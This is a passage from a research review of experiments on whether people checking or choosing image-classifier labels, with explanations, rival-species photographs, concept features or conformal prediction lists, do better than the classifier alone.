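The average differences here are about +1.8 on ImageNet and −0.2 on birds, slightly lower than the published ones, perhaps because the cut-offs chosen on the small samples were not exactly the same. All four teams do better than the automatic rule on ImageNet, but three of them do slightly worse on birds, so the claim that teams consistently outperform the model is not true for birds.

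The team and the automatic rule both accept labels above the confidence cut-off. Below it, the rule rejects every label, while people judge each one. Rejecting everything is right for 63% of ResNet-50's low-scoring ImageNet labels, and people were right on about 85%. Because people check only 11.5% of the photographs, this difference of 21 or 22 points raises the team's overall accuracy by about 2.5 points. For birds, rejecting everything is right 61% of the time and people were right 59% of the time, so human checking did not improve accuracy.

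### A mismatch in the estimate

The estimate of H is also flawed. Because half the labels in the trials were wrong, almost all the low-scoring ones were wrong. In the 329 trials where ResNet-50 scored a bird label below 0.55, only 31 labels (9%) were correct, compared with about 39% of such labels in the full collection. H therefore mostly measures how well people reject wrong labels rather than how well they accept correct ones.

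Correcting for this matters most for plain neighbours on birds, because users who saw them were good at accepting correct labels but poor at rejecting wrong ones. The correction raises that team's accuracy by about one percentage point, to roughly the level of the automatic rule, and changes the other estimates by less than half a point. These corrections are approximate because few trials tested correct labels with low scores, but the pattern stays the same, with a gain of about two points on ImageNet and almost none on birds.

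The number of answers also limits how precisely small differences can be measured. H for ResNet-50 was estimated from 455 answers for ImageNet and 329 for birds, with standard errors of about 1.7 and 2.7 points. Because people check only a small share of the photographs, this adds an error of about 0.2 points to team accuracy in each case. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because several answers came from the same person or concerned the same photograph. The ImageNet gain is still far too large to be due to chance, but the published bird gain of 0.02 points can't be distinguished from zero or a small loss.

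### Where people knew more than the score

The results for the no-explanation group show where people's judgement was useful. This table uses the natural mix of correct and wrong labels at each level of ResNet-50's confidence.

| Confidence score | ImageNet: people | ImageNet: AI-only | Birds: people | Birds: AI-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or more | 92% | 95% | 88% | 93% |
| 0.35 to 0.75 | 78% | 64% | 57% | 59% |
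| Below 0.35 | 86% | 68% | too few trials | 72% |

On ImageNet, people did better than the automatic rule except at the highest confidence levels, where they rejected too many correct labels. This suggests that a cut-off chosen for the rule alone is too low for a team. With a cut-off of 0.75, people would check 30% of the photographs and the team would be right about 90.8% of the time, compared with roughly 88.5% at the original cut-off and 88.4% if people checked every label. The best cut-off is uncertain because this calculation uses the same answers to choose it and to measure the result.

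There is no equivalent improvement for birds. With plain neighbours and a cut-off of 0.75, the team would reach about 88%, and the difference from the automatic rule's 87.7% could be due to chance. With the boxes, the team would fall to about 84%, because people would reject many correct labels that had middling scores.

People checking ResNet-50's bird labels were much less accurate than a simple rule would have been. In the balanced trials, accepting only labels with a score of at least 0.9 would have been right 81% of the time, while people, who saw both the scores and the birds, were right 65.5% of the time. In the balanced ImageNet trials, the best cut-off would only have matched people's accuracy of about 82%, though the table shows that people and the rule were often right about different photographs. People could recognise an ImageNet object that the network was unsure about, but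 they seldom knew enough about a bird to improve on the score.

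## Experiments that change what the checker is shown

In the dog and bird experiments, most explanations changed how readily people said Yes without making them much better at telling correct labels from wrong ones. This may be because the explanations mainly showed evidence for the predicted class and left out the closest alternatives. Researchers have tried other approaches, such as showing photographs of alternative species, letting users question the classifier, and describing features anyone can see.

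### What an explanation conveys without the name

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured how much an explanation conveys by itself. They ran 19 studies on Mechanical Turk, each with 50 people, using photographs from CUB-200 and ImageNet. They hid the names of the predicted classes so that people couldn't ignore the explanation and check an ImageNet label by looking for a taxi or a teapot.

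The researchers tested four methods:

- GradCAM produces the same kind of heatmap as in the dog experiment.
- BagNet is a network that scores small regions of the photograph separately and predicts the class with the highest total. Its heatmaps show these scores.
- ProtoPNet compares regions of the photograph with stored patches of training photographs, called prototypes, and predicts the class with the highest weighted similarity. It has ten prototypes for each bird species.
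- ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree. At each step it looks for one prototype in the photograph and takes one of two branches, until it reaches a species. The tree has 511 decision points, so the researchers simplified it for participants.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. This is close to verification, except that the predicted class is not named. The sensitivity (d′) in the table comes from the published acceptance and rejection rates.

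| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 32.8% | 0.15 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 42.4% | 0.50 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 46.4% | 0.53 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 37.2% | 0.09 |
| GradCAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 44.8% | 0.42 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 35.6% | 0.04 |

People believed between 54% and 67% of the wrong predictions for birds, and between 55% and 64% for ImageNet. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. However, people leaned towards Yes about as much as in the dog experiment. The bigger problem is that they could barely tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

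Hiding the names also removed people's usual advantage on everyday objects. In the earlier bird experiment, people without explanations judged ImageNet labels much more accurately than bird labels. With names hidden, GradCAM users did somewhat better on ImageNet than on birds, and BagNet users did worse. The networks and photographs differed between the experiments, but the result suggests that people find ImageNet labels easier to check mainly because they know what the names mean.

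In the distinction task, participants saw explanations for four candidate classes and picked the correct one, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. When the network had labelled a bird correctly, participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. On ImageNet, the figures were 51.2% for GradCAM and 38.4% for BagNet. When the network was wrong, participants were close to chance on both birds and ImageNet, with accuracy between 26% and 32%.

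GradCAM's 71.2% is less useful than it looks. Kim and colleagues also asked participants which class they thought the network had chosen. When the network had mislabelled a bird, participants shown GradCAM heatmaps identified its choice 53.6% of the time but the true species only 26.4%. They could partly tell from the heatmaps which class the network favoured, which a checker ordinarily knows already, but not whether the network was right.

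Prototypes let people compare one patch of a bird with another, but people's ratings of how similar the patches were had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's own similarity scores. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so difficulty with decision trees doesn't explain the mismatch.

People often like explanations that do little for their accuracy. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), an interview study with users of the bird-identification app Merlin, found that participants tended to prefer prototypes and expected them to help verify the app's answers. One participant noticed a weakness in the matched parts: "Very few bird species are differentiated based on their feet." Participants in *HIVE* said that a model without explanations would have to be 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it over one with explanations.

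*HIVE* had no comparison group without explanations, because people given neither a class name nor an explanation would have had nothing to judge. Its results therefore show how little these explanations convey on their own, but not what they add when the checker also has a class name and sample photographs.

### Adding photographs of rival species

In *PCNN*, Nguyen and colleagues tested a way to show users which other species a bird could be. One group of 33 lay users saw the five training photographs of the predicted species that were most similar to the photograph being classified. Another group of 27 saw one photograph from each of the classifier's top five species. Both groups then accepted or rejected the predicted species.

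| | Five photographs of the predicted species | One photograph from each of the top five species |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Correct decisions if half the labels are wrong | 56.6% | 64.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Criterion (c) | −1.05 | −0.43 |
| Correct decisions at the classifier's real accuracy | 83.2% | 76.3% |

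Nguyen and colleagues report overall accuracies of 54.55% for the group that saw only the predicted species and 64.58% for the other group, a difference of about ten points. The first group happened to judge more wrong labels (525) than correct ones (465), which lowered its score. With equal numbers of wrong and correct labels, the difference would be about eight points.

Most of this gain comes from greater caution. Showing the rival species also seems to have raised d′, which is promising because the coloured boxes in the earlier bird experiment did not. However, the increase of 0.24 has a standard error of at least 0.14. The researchers also used volunteers from their own institution and did not screen out careless ones.

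People who saw rival species also saw only one photograph of the predicted species instead of five. They may therefore have doubted some correct labels because they hadn't seen how much that species varies. With several photographs of each species, people might have accepted more of the correct labels, though the display would have taken longer to study.

### When the extra caution is worth its cost

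The classifier in this experiment is right 88.59% of the time, so accepting every label would lead to fewer errors than either kind of check. The check with rival species would lead to the most. Out of 1,000 photographs, about 886 would have correct labels and 114 wrong ones. People who saw only the predicted species would catch 25 of the wrong labels but reject 80 correct ones. People who saw rival species would catch 56 wrong labels but reject 179 correct ones.

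Checkers who also see the rival species thus catch 31 more wrong labels but reject 99 more correct ones than those who see only the predicted species. Showing the rivals is better if missing a wrong label does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. Showing only the predicted species is better than no check above a ratio of about 3.1, so it is the best choice only between about 3.1 and 3.2. At a ratio of five, the total harm is 571 units without a check, 523 with only the predicted species and 468 with the rivals as well.

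Such a check could suit someone who is collecting bird photographs and has more than they need. Of the labels that people accept, 90.1% would be correct if they are shown only the predicted species and 92.4% if they are also shown the rivals, compared with 88.6% without a check. That is a small improvement for the work of checking every photograph, and an automatic cut-off on the confidence score might do as well.

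If both mistakes are equally harmful, being less strict would not help much either, because with a d′ of 0.82, even the best cut-off would gain less than 0.1 percentage points over not checking.

### The evidence was in the photographs

People who saw rival species still accepted half of the wrong labels, although many of these people were probably shown a photograph of the right species. The classifier worked in two stages, and when the first stage was wrong, the right species was among its top five predictions about 82% of the time.

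The second stage's results show that the photographs contained useful evidence. In this stage, a network compares the new photograph with the most similar training photograph from each of the top ten species and scores how likely each pair is to show the same species. Nguyen and colleagues multiplied these scores by the first stage's confidence scores and ranked the species again. This raised accuracy from 85.83% to 88.59% on birds, but only from 85.82% to 86.31% on dogs.

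So a trained network could use this kind of comparison to improve the labels, while lay users who made similar comparisons would have made the final decisions worse. The tasks differed, though, because the network saw ten species and lay users saw five. The network had also learned from thousands of pairs of photographs, many of them of species that were hard for the classifier to separate, while lay users had no comparable practice. When the researchers chose the pairs of different species at random instead, the final accuracy was only 86.55%.

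### Letting people steer the classifier

Another approach lets the checker test how easily the classifier's answer changes. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* describes an interactive version of CHM-Corr, the patch-matching classifier from the earlier bird experiment. Users select squares on a grid over the photograph, and the classifier makes a new prediction from only those squares. In one example, it labelled a cardinal "summer tanager" when it used patches of the body, but "cardinal" after the user added the beak.

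The researchers tested this with 18 people who knew machine learning well, mostly master's and doctoral students. They completed 70 sets of 20 decisions, 28 with the usual fixed explanation and 42 with the interactive one. About half the labels were wrong. Participants steered the classifier about twice per photograph on average.

Their accuracy was 72.68% with the fixed explanation and 73.57% with the interactive one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.749). With the fixed explanation, they accepted 85.21% of correct labels and rejected 60.13% of wrong ones (d′ = 1.30). With the interactive explanation, they accepted 86.79% of correct labels and rejected 59.39% of wrong ones (d′ = 1.35). At these rates, break-even accuracy is 80% to 82%, slightly below the classifier's 83%, so even these participants would have done no better than accepting every label.

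People treated an unchanged label as a sign that it was right. When the original label was correct, they accepted it 90.80% of the time if it stayed the same after steering, compared with 75.21% if the classifier switched to a wrong one. When the original label was wrong, they rejected it 52.55% of the time if it stayed the same and 65.43% if it changed to the right species. Label changes therefore helped people reject wrong labels but also made them less likely to accept correct ones. For example, the classifier correctly labelled one rufous hummingbird but switched to "Anna's hummingbird" after steering, which gave the user a reason to reject the correct label.

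A changed label was weak evidence that the original label was wrong. The published averages suggest that steering changed roughly a quarter of the correct labels and more than half of the wrong ones. A rule that rejected every changed label would have been right on 64% to 73% of the balanced trials, at best about as accurate as people with the fixed explanation.

The researchers offer two reasons for the lack of improvement. Birds in CUB-200 are usually clear and near the centre of the photo, so the classifier can usually find them without help. The right species may also be missing from the 50 training photos that the classifier considers. In one case, steering changed the label for a chipping sparrow from Baird's sparrow to clay-colored, vesper and then savannah sparrow, but never to chipping sparrow. Steering might be more useful for cluttered photos in which a classifier often attends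 to the wrong thing.

### Questions about stripes instead of species

The evidence so far suggests that explanations rarely let lay users check labels for similar classes. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) provide the best counter-example in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* They asked people to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. The classifier was a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts which named features a bird has and then predicts the species from those features alone.

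The model uses six features: a warm-colored eyebrow, a warm-colored chest, plain sides, a crested head, a white throat and a striped chest. It gives each feature a value between −1 (absent) and 1 (present), multiplies the value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the total is zero or more, it predicts a Savannah sparrow. Otherwise, it predicts a Le Conte's sparrow.

A user can correct a feature and see the prediction change. Suppose the model gives "striped chest" a value of −0.5 with a weight of 1, and the other five features add up to −0.4. The total is −0.9, so the model predicts Le Conte's. A user who can see stripes clicks on the feature, which changes its value to 1. The total rises to 0.6, and the prediction changes to Savannah. The user has to recognise a striped chest but needn't know anything about either sparrow.

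Bogani and colleagues analysed answers from 342 lay users. Each person chose between the two species for ten photographs, eight of which the model had labelled correctly. With only two species, choosing the one the model predicted amounts to accepting its label. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones and could be off by several points because of rounding.

| What people saw | All photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
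|---|---|---|---|
| No help from the model | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and features | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and features they could change | 83% | 89% | 60% |
| The same, without people who never changed a feature | 86% | 91% | 65% |

People who could change the features were right more often than unaided people (73%) and more often than the model (80%). This is complementarity on similar classes, which the experiments with dogs and with all 200 bird species did not clearly show. People also mostly used the features as intended, changing 33% of those the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right.

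However, the advantage over the model is small, and with a standard error of at least 1.3 points, the three-point lead is fairly uncertain. The advantage over seeing only the label was not statistically significant for the whole group. It became narrowly significant (p = 0.049) after Bogani and colleagues excluded the 35% of people who had never changed a feature, but those who remained may simply have been more motivated.

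Bogani and colleagues answer that excluding the same kind of participant made no difference in a companion study, in which 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. This is some evidence that motivation is not the whole explanation, although effort may help more with an unfamiliar bird than with an email. The email features, such as "time pressure", were also harder to judge objectively. Accuracy in the email study rose from 76% without help to 81% with the label and 83% with features, but changing the features did not improve it.

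The bird study also favoured the method by using two species that people could manage to tell apart and photographs that clearly showed all six features. It used only 20 photographs, and the model had mislabelled four of them, so the results for wrong labels depend heavily on those four. The researchers also excluded 38% of the people they recruited, mainly for failing attention checks. Most of these failures were in the group without help, which, if anything, should have left an unusually attentive comparison group and made the benefit look smaller.

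The method is much less certain to work with 200 species. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, some people accepted the label "Le Conte's sparrow" or "Savannah sparrow" for a Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow, which was not in the two-species task. Six features that separate two sparrows may not separate either one from a third. A longer list of species needs more features, and Bogani and colleagues warn that these could overload the user. One possible solution is to show only the features that separate the classifier's first choice from the most likely alternatives.

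A better classifier would also remove much of the benefit. Break-even accuracy was about 85% for everyone who could change features and 88% for those who did. These figures are among the highest for similar classes in any of the experiments, but several classifiers of 200 bird species are already that accurate.

### Descriptions that are wrong or too general

Descriptions of features help only if they match the photograph. CUB-200 records features for each species as a whole, so a bird seen from behind may still be listed as having a striped breast. Bogani and colleagues removed such cases by hand. In ordinary use, a checker would sometimes read about stripes that aren't visible and might reject a correct label.

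*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) examined how wrong explanations affected 136 people identifying bird species. An explanation can be wrong even when the label is right, for example by describing the wrong wing for a correctly named bird. The explanations were in ordinary language, according to a summary by Morrison and Spitzer. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a review of such research, reports that incorrect explanations in a bird-classification study lowered accuracy, particularly for non-experts. We would expect this if experts can notice a false description and lay users have to take it on trust.

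The harm may also continue after people stop seeing the explanations. The same review describes a study in which people classified architectural styles while working with an AI that gave text explanations. Incorrect explanations made them less accurate both during this work and when they later did the task alone.

A true description of a bird may not distinguish its species from another. *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025), a study of verbal explanations, used five species with overlapping features. Two were yellow and three had black wings, so neither feature identified a single species, but an orange bill and a black forehead did. A system that describes whatever is most conspicuous may say only that the bird is yellow and leave out the orange bill, which the checker needs to know about.

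### Warning people about likely mistakes

A system can tell users which kinds of label tend to be wrong, instead of explaining one label. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such warnings with 225 people on fake reviews, satellite images and birds. Each person judged 30 items, ten of which came from groups in which the AI did unusually badly. People in one condition saw a description of the AI's accuracy on those groups.

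Across the three tasks, the warnings could improve people's accuracy. People corrected more of the AI's mistakes on items with warnings and relied on the AI more on items without them. But the benefit depended on how obvious the mistakes were and whether people could supply the right answer once they knew the AI was wrong. People who only accept or reject labels don't need to supply the right answer.

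A warning can help even if the user sees no difference between the species. If a classifier's "house wren" labels are right only 40% of the time, someone who rejects them all will be right 60% of the time. But a program could apply that rule without a person. People do better than the program only if they can tell which of these labels are correct, which still requires knowing what distinguishes the species.

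### Teaching people the difference

Short training could give lay users some of that knowledge. Evidence suggests that familiarity matters separately from the number of classes. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) showed 96 people example-based explanations for handwritten digits, either in familiar numerals or in the numerals of Kannada, a language of southern India. Although both sets have ten classes, people differed sharply between the two in how quickly they responded and how correct and helpful they found the explanations. This doesn't completely isolate familiarity, because some Kannada digits may also look more alike.

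*Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me* (2021) used a classifier to teach people where to look. Participants tried to find a photograph of the same species as a given bird. Those who failed tried again with a guide that highlighted the regions most useful to the classifier, and the guide helped them correct their choices. The researchers took steps to stop people from changing an answer just because they knew it was wrong. But because only people who had chosen wrongly saw the guide, the study can't show how often it would lead someone to abandon a correct answer. In the accept-or-reject experiments, that was the main drawback of helping people catch mistakes.

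*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,150 people learned to predict a classifier's decisions. Seeing uninformative explanations while they learned made their predictions worse than seeing no explanations. However, someone can learn to predict a classifier's decisions well without learning to spot its mistakes.

Lessons might work better if they compared similar species, since the comparison network in *PCNN* learned more from pairs of similar species than from random pairs. The improved interface for labelling dog breeds combined such comparisons with immediate feedback. A short lesson could include both, but covering every similar pair among 200 species would make it long. Teaching only the few pairs that a particular classifier confuses most often would be more practical.

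The theory gives a rough estimate of how much people would have to learn. With the *PCNN* classifier, accepting every label is the correct decision 88.6% of the time. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, raising d′ from 0.82 to 1.3, about the level of the machine-learning experts with fixed explanations, would allow checkers to decide correctly 89.5% of the time. Raising it to 1.94, the level of people checking ImageNet labels without explanations, could bring them to 92.0%. Both estimates assume the best possible cut-off, so the training would also have to teach people that most of the labels they see are correct.

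## Experiments in which people choose from a list of classes

When people pick a label from a list instead of checking a single label, they have to rule out every other option, so the number of options directly affects their accuracy.

### Hard photographs of easy classes

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, used 1,200 ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday classes, such as chair, oven, bear and truck. People can tell most of these classes apart at a glance, so the researchers made the task hard by distorting the photographs with four levels of phase noise, which randomly shifts the patterns of light and dark that make up an image. Each of 145 people sorted 200 pictures into the 16 classes and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five networks classified the same pictures.

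People were more accurate than the networks at the lowest noise level but less accurate than most of them at the highest, according to *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, which reuses the data.

People never saw the networks' answers. Steyvers and colleagues later used a statistical model to combine one person's answer with one network's answer. The table gives the accuracy of these pairs, averaged over the five networks.

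| What the model used | Noise 80 | Noise 95 | Noise 110 | Noise 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two labels only | 89.5% | 85.8% | 76.9% | 63.6% |
| Labels, both confidences and typical mistakes for each class | 93.3% | 90.6% | 85.0% | 74.8% |

When the person and the network disagree and only their labels are known, the best policy is to choose the label from whichever is more accurate overall. The accuracy in the first row should therefore be close to that of the better of the two alone. If so, the extra information raised accuracy by about four percentage points at the lowest noise level and 11 at the highest. The network's confidence scores contributed the most, followed by the person's confidence rating and the record of typical mistakes, which contributed about equally.

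Combining people and networks helped because different pictures were hard for each. The estimated correlation between a person's and a network's underlying confidence was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. For some pictures, all six people who saw them were unsure and at most one was right, while at least four of the five networks were right. For other pictures, the reverse was true.

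Steyvers and colleagues also used a stricter test of complementarity than usual, in which a person paired with a network had to outperform both a pair of people and a pair of networks. Mixed pairs passed only when the person and the network had fairly close accuracies on their own. Pairing a person with AlexNet, a weak network, did not always help more than pairing them with a second person.

The researchers derive a formula for the accuracy of any pair:

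accuracy = ∫ Φ(x)^(L − 1) · φ(x − r) dx

Here L is the number of classes, φ is the standard normal curve, Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x, and r measures how strongly the pair's combined evidence favours the right class. The same calculation earlier gave 86% for two names and 13% for 200. A larger L lowers every pair's accuracy, but the pair with the highest r is the most accurate for any L. This contradicts the bound proposed by Guo and colleagues, in which the highest error correlation a useful pair can have falls as classes are added. However, the formula assumes that every wrong class is equally easy to rule out, so it describes the effect of the number of classes but not of their similarity.

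People may not combine their own answer with an AI's as well as a statistical model does. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people chose among the same 16 categories for blurred pictures, then saw an AI's label and decided whether to switch to it. Half of them knew that a researcher would review in a short video call afterwards how often they had switched. This half switched 4.5 percentage points less often than the others, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower, although their pay depended only on being right.

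### How a classifier can choose the length of a list

With 1,000 classes, a person needs some way to narrow the options, such as a prediction set, which is a short list of candidate labels. The simplest kind always contains the network's top three or top ten labels. Conformal prediction instead makes the list longer when the network's confidence is lower, and sets the cut-off so that a chosen proportion of lists contain the right label.

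*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains the common version of conformal prediction. This version needs photographs with known labels that the network did not train on. Suppose there are nine and the target rate is 80%.

1. For each photograph, note the share that the network gave to the right label. Say these shares are 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.67, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.08.
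2. Subtract each share from one to get a misfit score: 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.19, 0.33, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.92.
3. Multiply the target by the number of photographs plus one, rounding up if necessary. Here 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the eighth-smallest misfit score, 0.80, becomes the cut-off.
4. For a new photograph, list every label with a misfit score of 0.80 or less, which means every label with a share of at least 0.20.

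If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other nine, the misfit score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the list includes the correct label. This 80% chance holds even if the network is poor or its confidence scores are misleading, although a poor network will produce long lists.

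If the network gives a photograph of a teapot a share of 0.93 for "teapot", the list contains only that label. If it gives a photograph of a sled dog 0.36 for "malamute", 0.31 for "Eskimo dog", 0.24 for "Siberian husky" and 0.09 for "timber wolf", the list contains the three dog breeds. Raising the target to 90% would move the cut-off to the ninth misfit score, 0.92, and add "timber wolf" to the list.

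The length of the list depends much more on how many classes resemble the photograph than on how many classes there are. When classes are alike, the network splits its score among them, and several pass the cut-off. Adding hundreds of unrelated classes would hardly lengthen the list for the sled dog, because each would receive a share close to zero.

The 80% is an average over all photographs. Lists could contain the right label 95% of the time for household objects and only 65% for dogs, and still meet the target if the two were equally common. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) points out that the guarantee also doesn't apply separately to lists with a single label. Accepting one-label lists without a human check requires a method that directly controls the accuracy of those labels.

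### Adaptive lists and lists of three

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether adaptive lists help people more than lists of a fixed length. It recruited 450 people for three tasks. In the first, people saw a photograph of a common object from an awkward angle for 0.22 seconds and chose the object's name from 20 classes. The photographs came from ObjectNet, a deliberately difficult collection. In the second task, people chose which of ten emotions a Reddit comment expressed. In the third, they chose which of 20 categories, such as athlete or political party, a name in a sentence belonged to.

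For each task, 50 people received no help, 50 saw the model's top three labels and 50 saw an adaptive list. Everyone could choose any class, even one not on the list. The researchers set the adaptive lists to contain the right label about as often as the top-three lists did.

| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first choice right | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Right label in the top three | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
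| Right label on the adaptive list | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average length of the adaptive list | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |

People with adaptive lists were significantly more accurate in all three tasks than people with lists of three or no list. Lists of three improved accuracy over no list for emotions and names, but the improvement for objects could have been chance. Adaptive lists saved a significant amount of time only with names. People sorting emotions were fastest with no list, though not significantly so.

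Adaptive lists helped most when they contained a single label. When Cresswell and colleagues replaced the object model with one whose top prediction was correct only 61.1% of the time, fewer lists had one label and the lists helped people less. A stronger model should therefore produce more one-label lists and help more. But a person given only one label is verifying it rather than choosing from a list.

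The emotions task is the best comparison for similar classes. The researchers gave it ten classes, half as many as the other two tasks, because they found it the hardest in preliminary tests. These include admiration, approval, love and optimism, which overlap far more than classes such as banana and broom. This suggests similarity matters more than number, although short comments may be hard to judge for other reasons too.

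People chose the correct emotion 59.1% of the time with adaptive lists and 55.4% of the time with lists of three. The correct label was on the adaptive list 91.8% of the time, so people must have passed over it in at least a third of those cases. They would have been more accurate if they had always accepted the model's first choice, but they couldn't tell which label that was. The researchers had left out the model's scores and its ranking of the labels, which could have helped people choose between similar classes.

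Names also gave worse results than the model alone. People beat the model on objects even without help, so the task doesn't show whether a list can help someone who knows less than the model. For a few classes the model often got wrong, such as bandage and bucket, people with adaptive lists tended to do worse than people with no help.

### A thousand labels and damaged photographs

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) tested lists with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each of 600 people labelled 16 photographs. They saw either no predictions, the network's top label with its score, its top ten labels with their scores, or an adaptive list without scores. They could search the classes by keyword or browse them in a hierarchy, and see an example photograph of any class.

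The network's first choice was right for 82.5% of ordinary photographs. To test people on less familiar material, the researchers took 12 of each person's 16 photographs from a set they had damaged with severe blur, snow or frost effects. They classed photographs as easy or hard by the share of its score that the network gave the right label. They balanced easy and hard photographs, and also shorter and longer lists.

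Overall, people were right 41% of the time without predictions, 63% with one label, 64% with ten and 66% with an adaptive list. The network's first choice would have been right on about 57.5% of this deliberately difficult mix of images. People were more accurate with any of the three displays than they or the network were alone, but the adaptive list was only slightly better than a single label.

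The averages hide large differences between kinds of photograph. The table shows four of them.

| Photographs | Average list length | First choice right | People with one label | People with ten labels | People with an adaptive list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged, hard, shorter lists | 8 | 40% | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Damaged, easy | 17 | 100% | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Damaged, hard, shorter lists | 30 | 0% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
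| Damaged, hard, longer lists | 91 | 10% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

People were more accurate with an adaptive list than with a single label when the single label was usually wrong. When the label was always right, people sometimes chose one of the extra options instead, and accuracy was ten points lower with the adaptive list. The absence of scores may also have lowered accuracy.

These results do not give a simple rule for when to show a list. The researchers needed the right answer to decide which photographs were hard, but a system in use would not have it. The length of the list is not a reliable sign of difficulty. Among the damaged photographs, the easy ones with longer lists averaged 28 labels and the hard ones with shorter lists averaged 30, yet the network's first choice was right for all of the first group and none of the second.

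It is hard to tell from this experiment even how list length affects people, because the longer and shorter lists belonged to different photographs. For hard, undamaged photographs, accuracy with adaptive lists fell from 74.2% when the lists were shorter to 52.8% when they averaged about 52 labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer lists demand more mental effort, but the photographs with longer lists may have been harder for other reasons. Among hard, damaged photographs, those with longer lists were evidently easier for people, who scored 52.2% on them without predictions, compared with 23.6% on those with shorter lists. Adaptive lists nearly doubled accuracy on the damaged photographs with shorter lists but made no difference on those with longer lists. Each group contained only ten photographs, so a few unusual ones could have shifted its average considerably.

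Zhang and colleagues also measured how wrong each answer was by counting the steps between the chosen label and the correct one in the hierarchy of classes. By this measure, confusing two terriers is a smaller error than mistaking a terrier for a teapot. For hard, damaged photographs with adaptive lists, the average distance was 4.2 steps with shorter lists and 3.4 with longer ones. The longer lists may have given people more clues to the right area of the hierarchy. Part of the difference arises because the longer lists led to somewhat more right answers, which count as zero steps.

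A wrong label can also be a useful clue. On hard, undamaged photographs with shorter lists, people who saw one label were right about as often as people who saw none, but their answers were closer to the truth. Someone who sees the wrong breed of dog still learns that the blurred shape is probably a dog. This helps less when the classes are similar, because the right family is already easy to find.

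### What people do with a list

A person given a list of labels with 95% coverage still has to choose one. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme kinds of user. An "expert verifier" picks the right label whenever it is on the list, so the list's length doesn't affect accuracy. A random guesser is equally likely to pick any listed label, so for a given coverage, accuracy is inversely proportional to the list's length. With three labels and 95% coverage, the verifier is right 95% of the time and the guesser about 32%.

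Real people fall between the verifier and the guesser. In the emotions task with lists of three, the verifier would have scored 94.4% and the guesser 31.5%. People scored 55.4%, closer to the guesser.

Hullman and colleagues distinguish people who use a list to confirm their own answer from people who use it to narrow the options. Among Zhang and colleagues' participants with adaptive lists, about 23% said they formed an idea first and then looked for it on the list, while 39% said they started with the predictions and judged those. Someone who has never heard of a malamute cannot think of it before seeing the list, so with unfamiliar breeds people will mostly use the list to narrow the options.

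Suppose a person thinks an Eskimo dog is twice as likely as a malamute, then sees a list containing only those two breeds. Under one rule that Hullman and colleagues describe, the person divides the guaranteed 95% in the same proportion, which gives about 63% to the Eskimo dog and 32% to the malamute. The choice still depends entirely on the person's prior belief. The rule also misapplies the guarantee, since the 95% is an average over all lists and the rate for this list could be much lower.

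They also argue that automation should give the best decisions if the person has no relevant information beyond what the model has. This is often nearly true of a lay user looking at a photograph of an unfamiliar bird. But a person who recognises a distorted bear or an oddly placed bucket knows things about those objects that the network may have failed to learn.

People can also be restricted to choosing from the list. Straitouri and Rodriguez tested this with the 16-class noisy photographs, and Hullman and colleagues report that people were more accurate when they had to choose from the list than when they could choose any class. This makes sense if people reject good lists more often than they correct bad ones. But the restriction also prevents people from correcting a list that lacks the right label.

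### Have researchers varied number and similarity separately?

No published experiment appears to have varied the number of classes and their similarity independently in a task where people chose labels, although a small or very recent one may exist.

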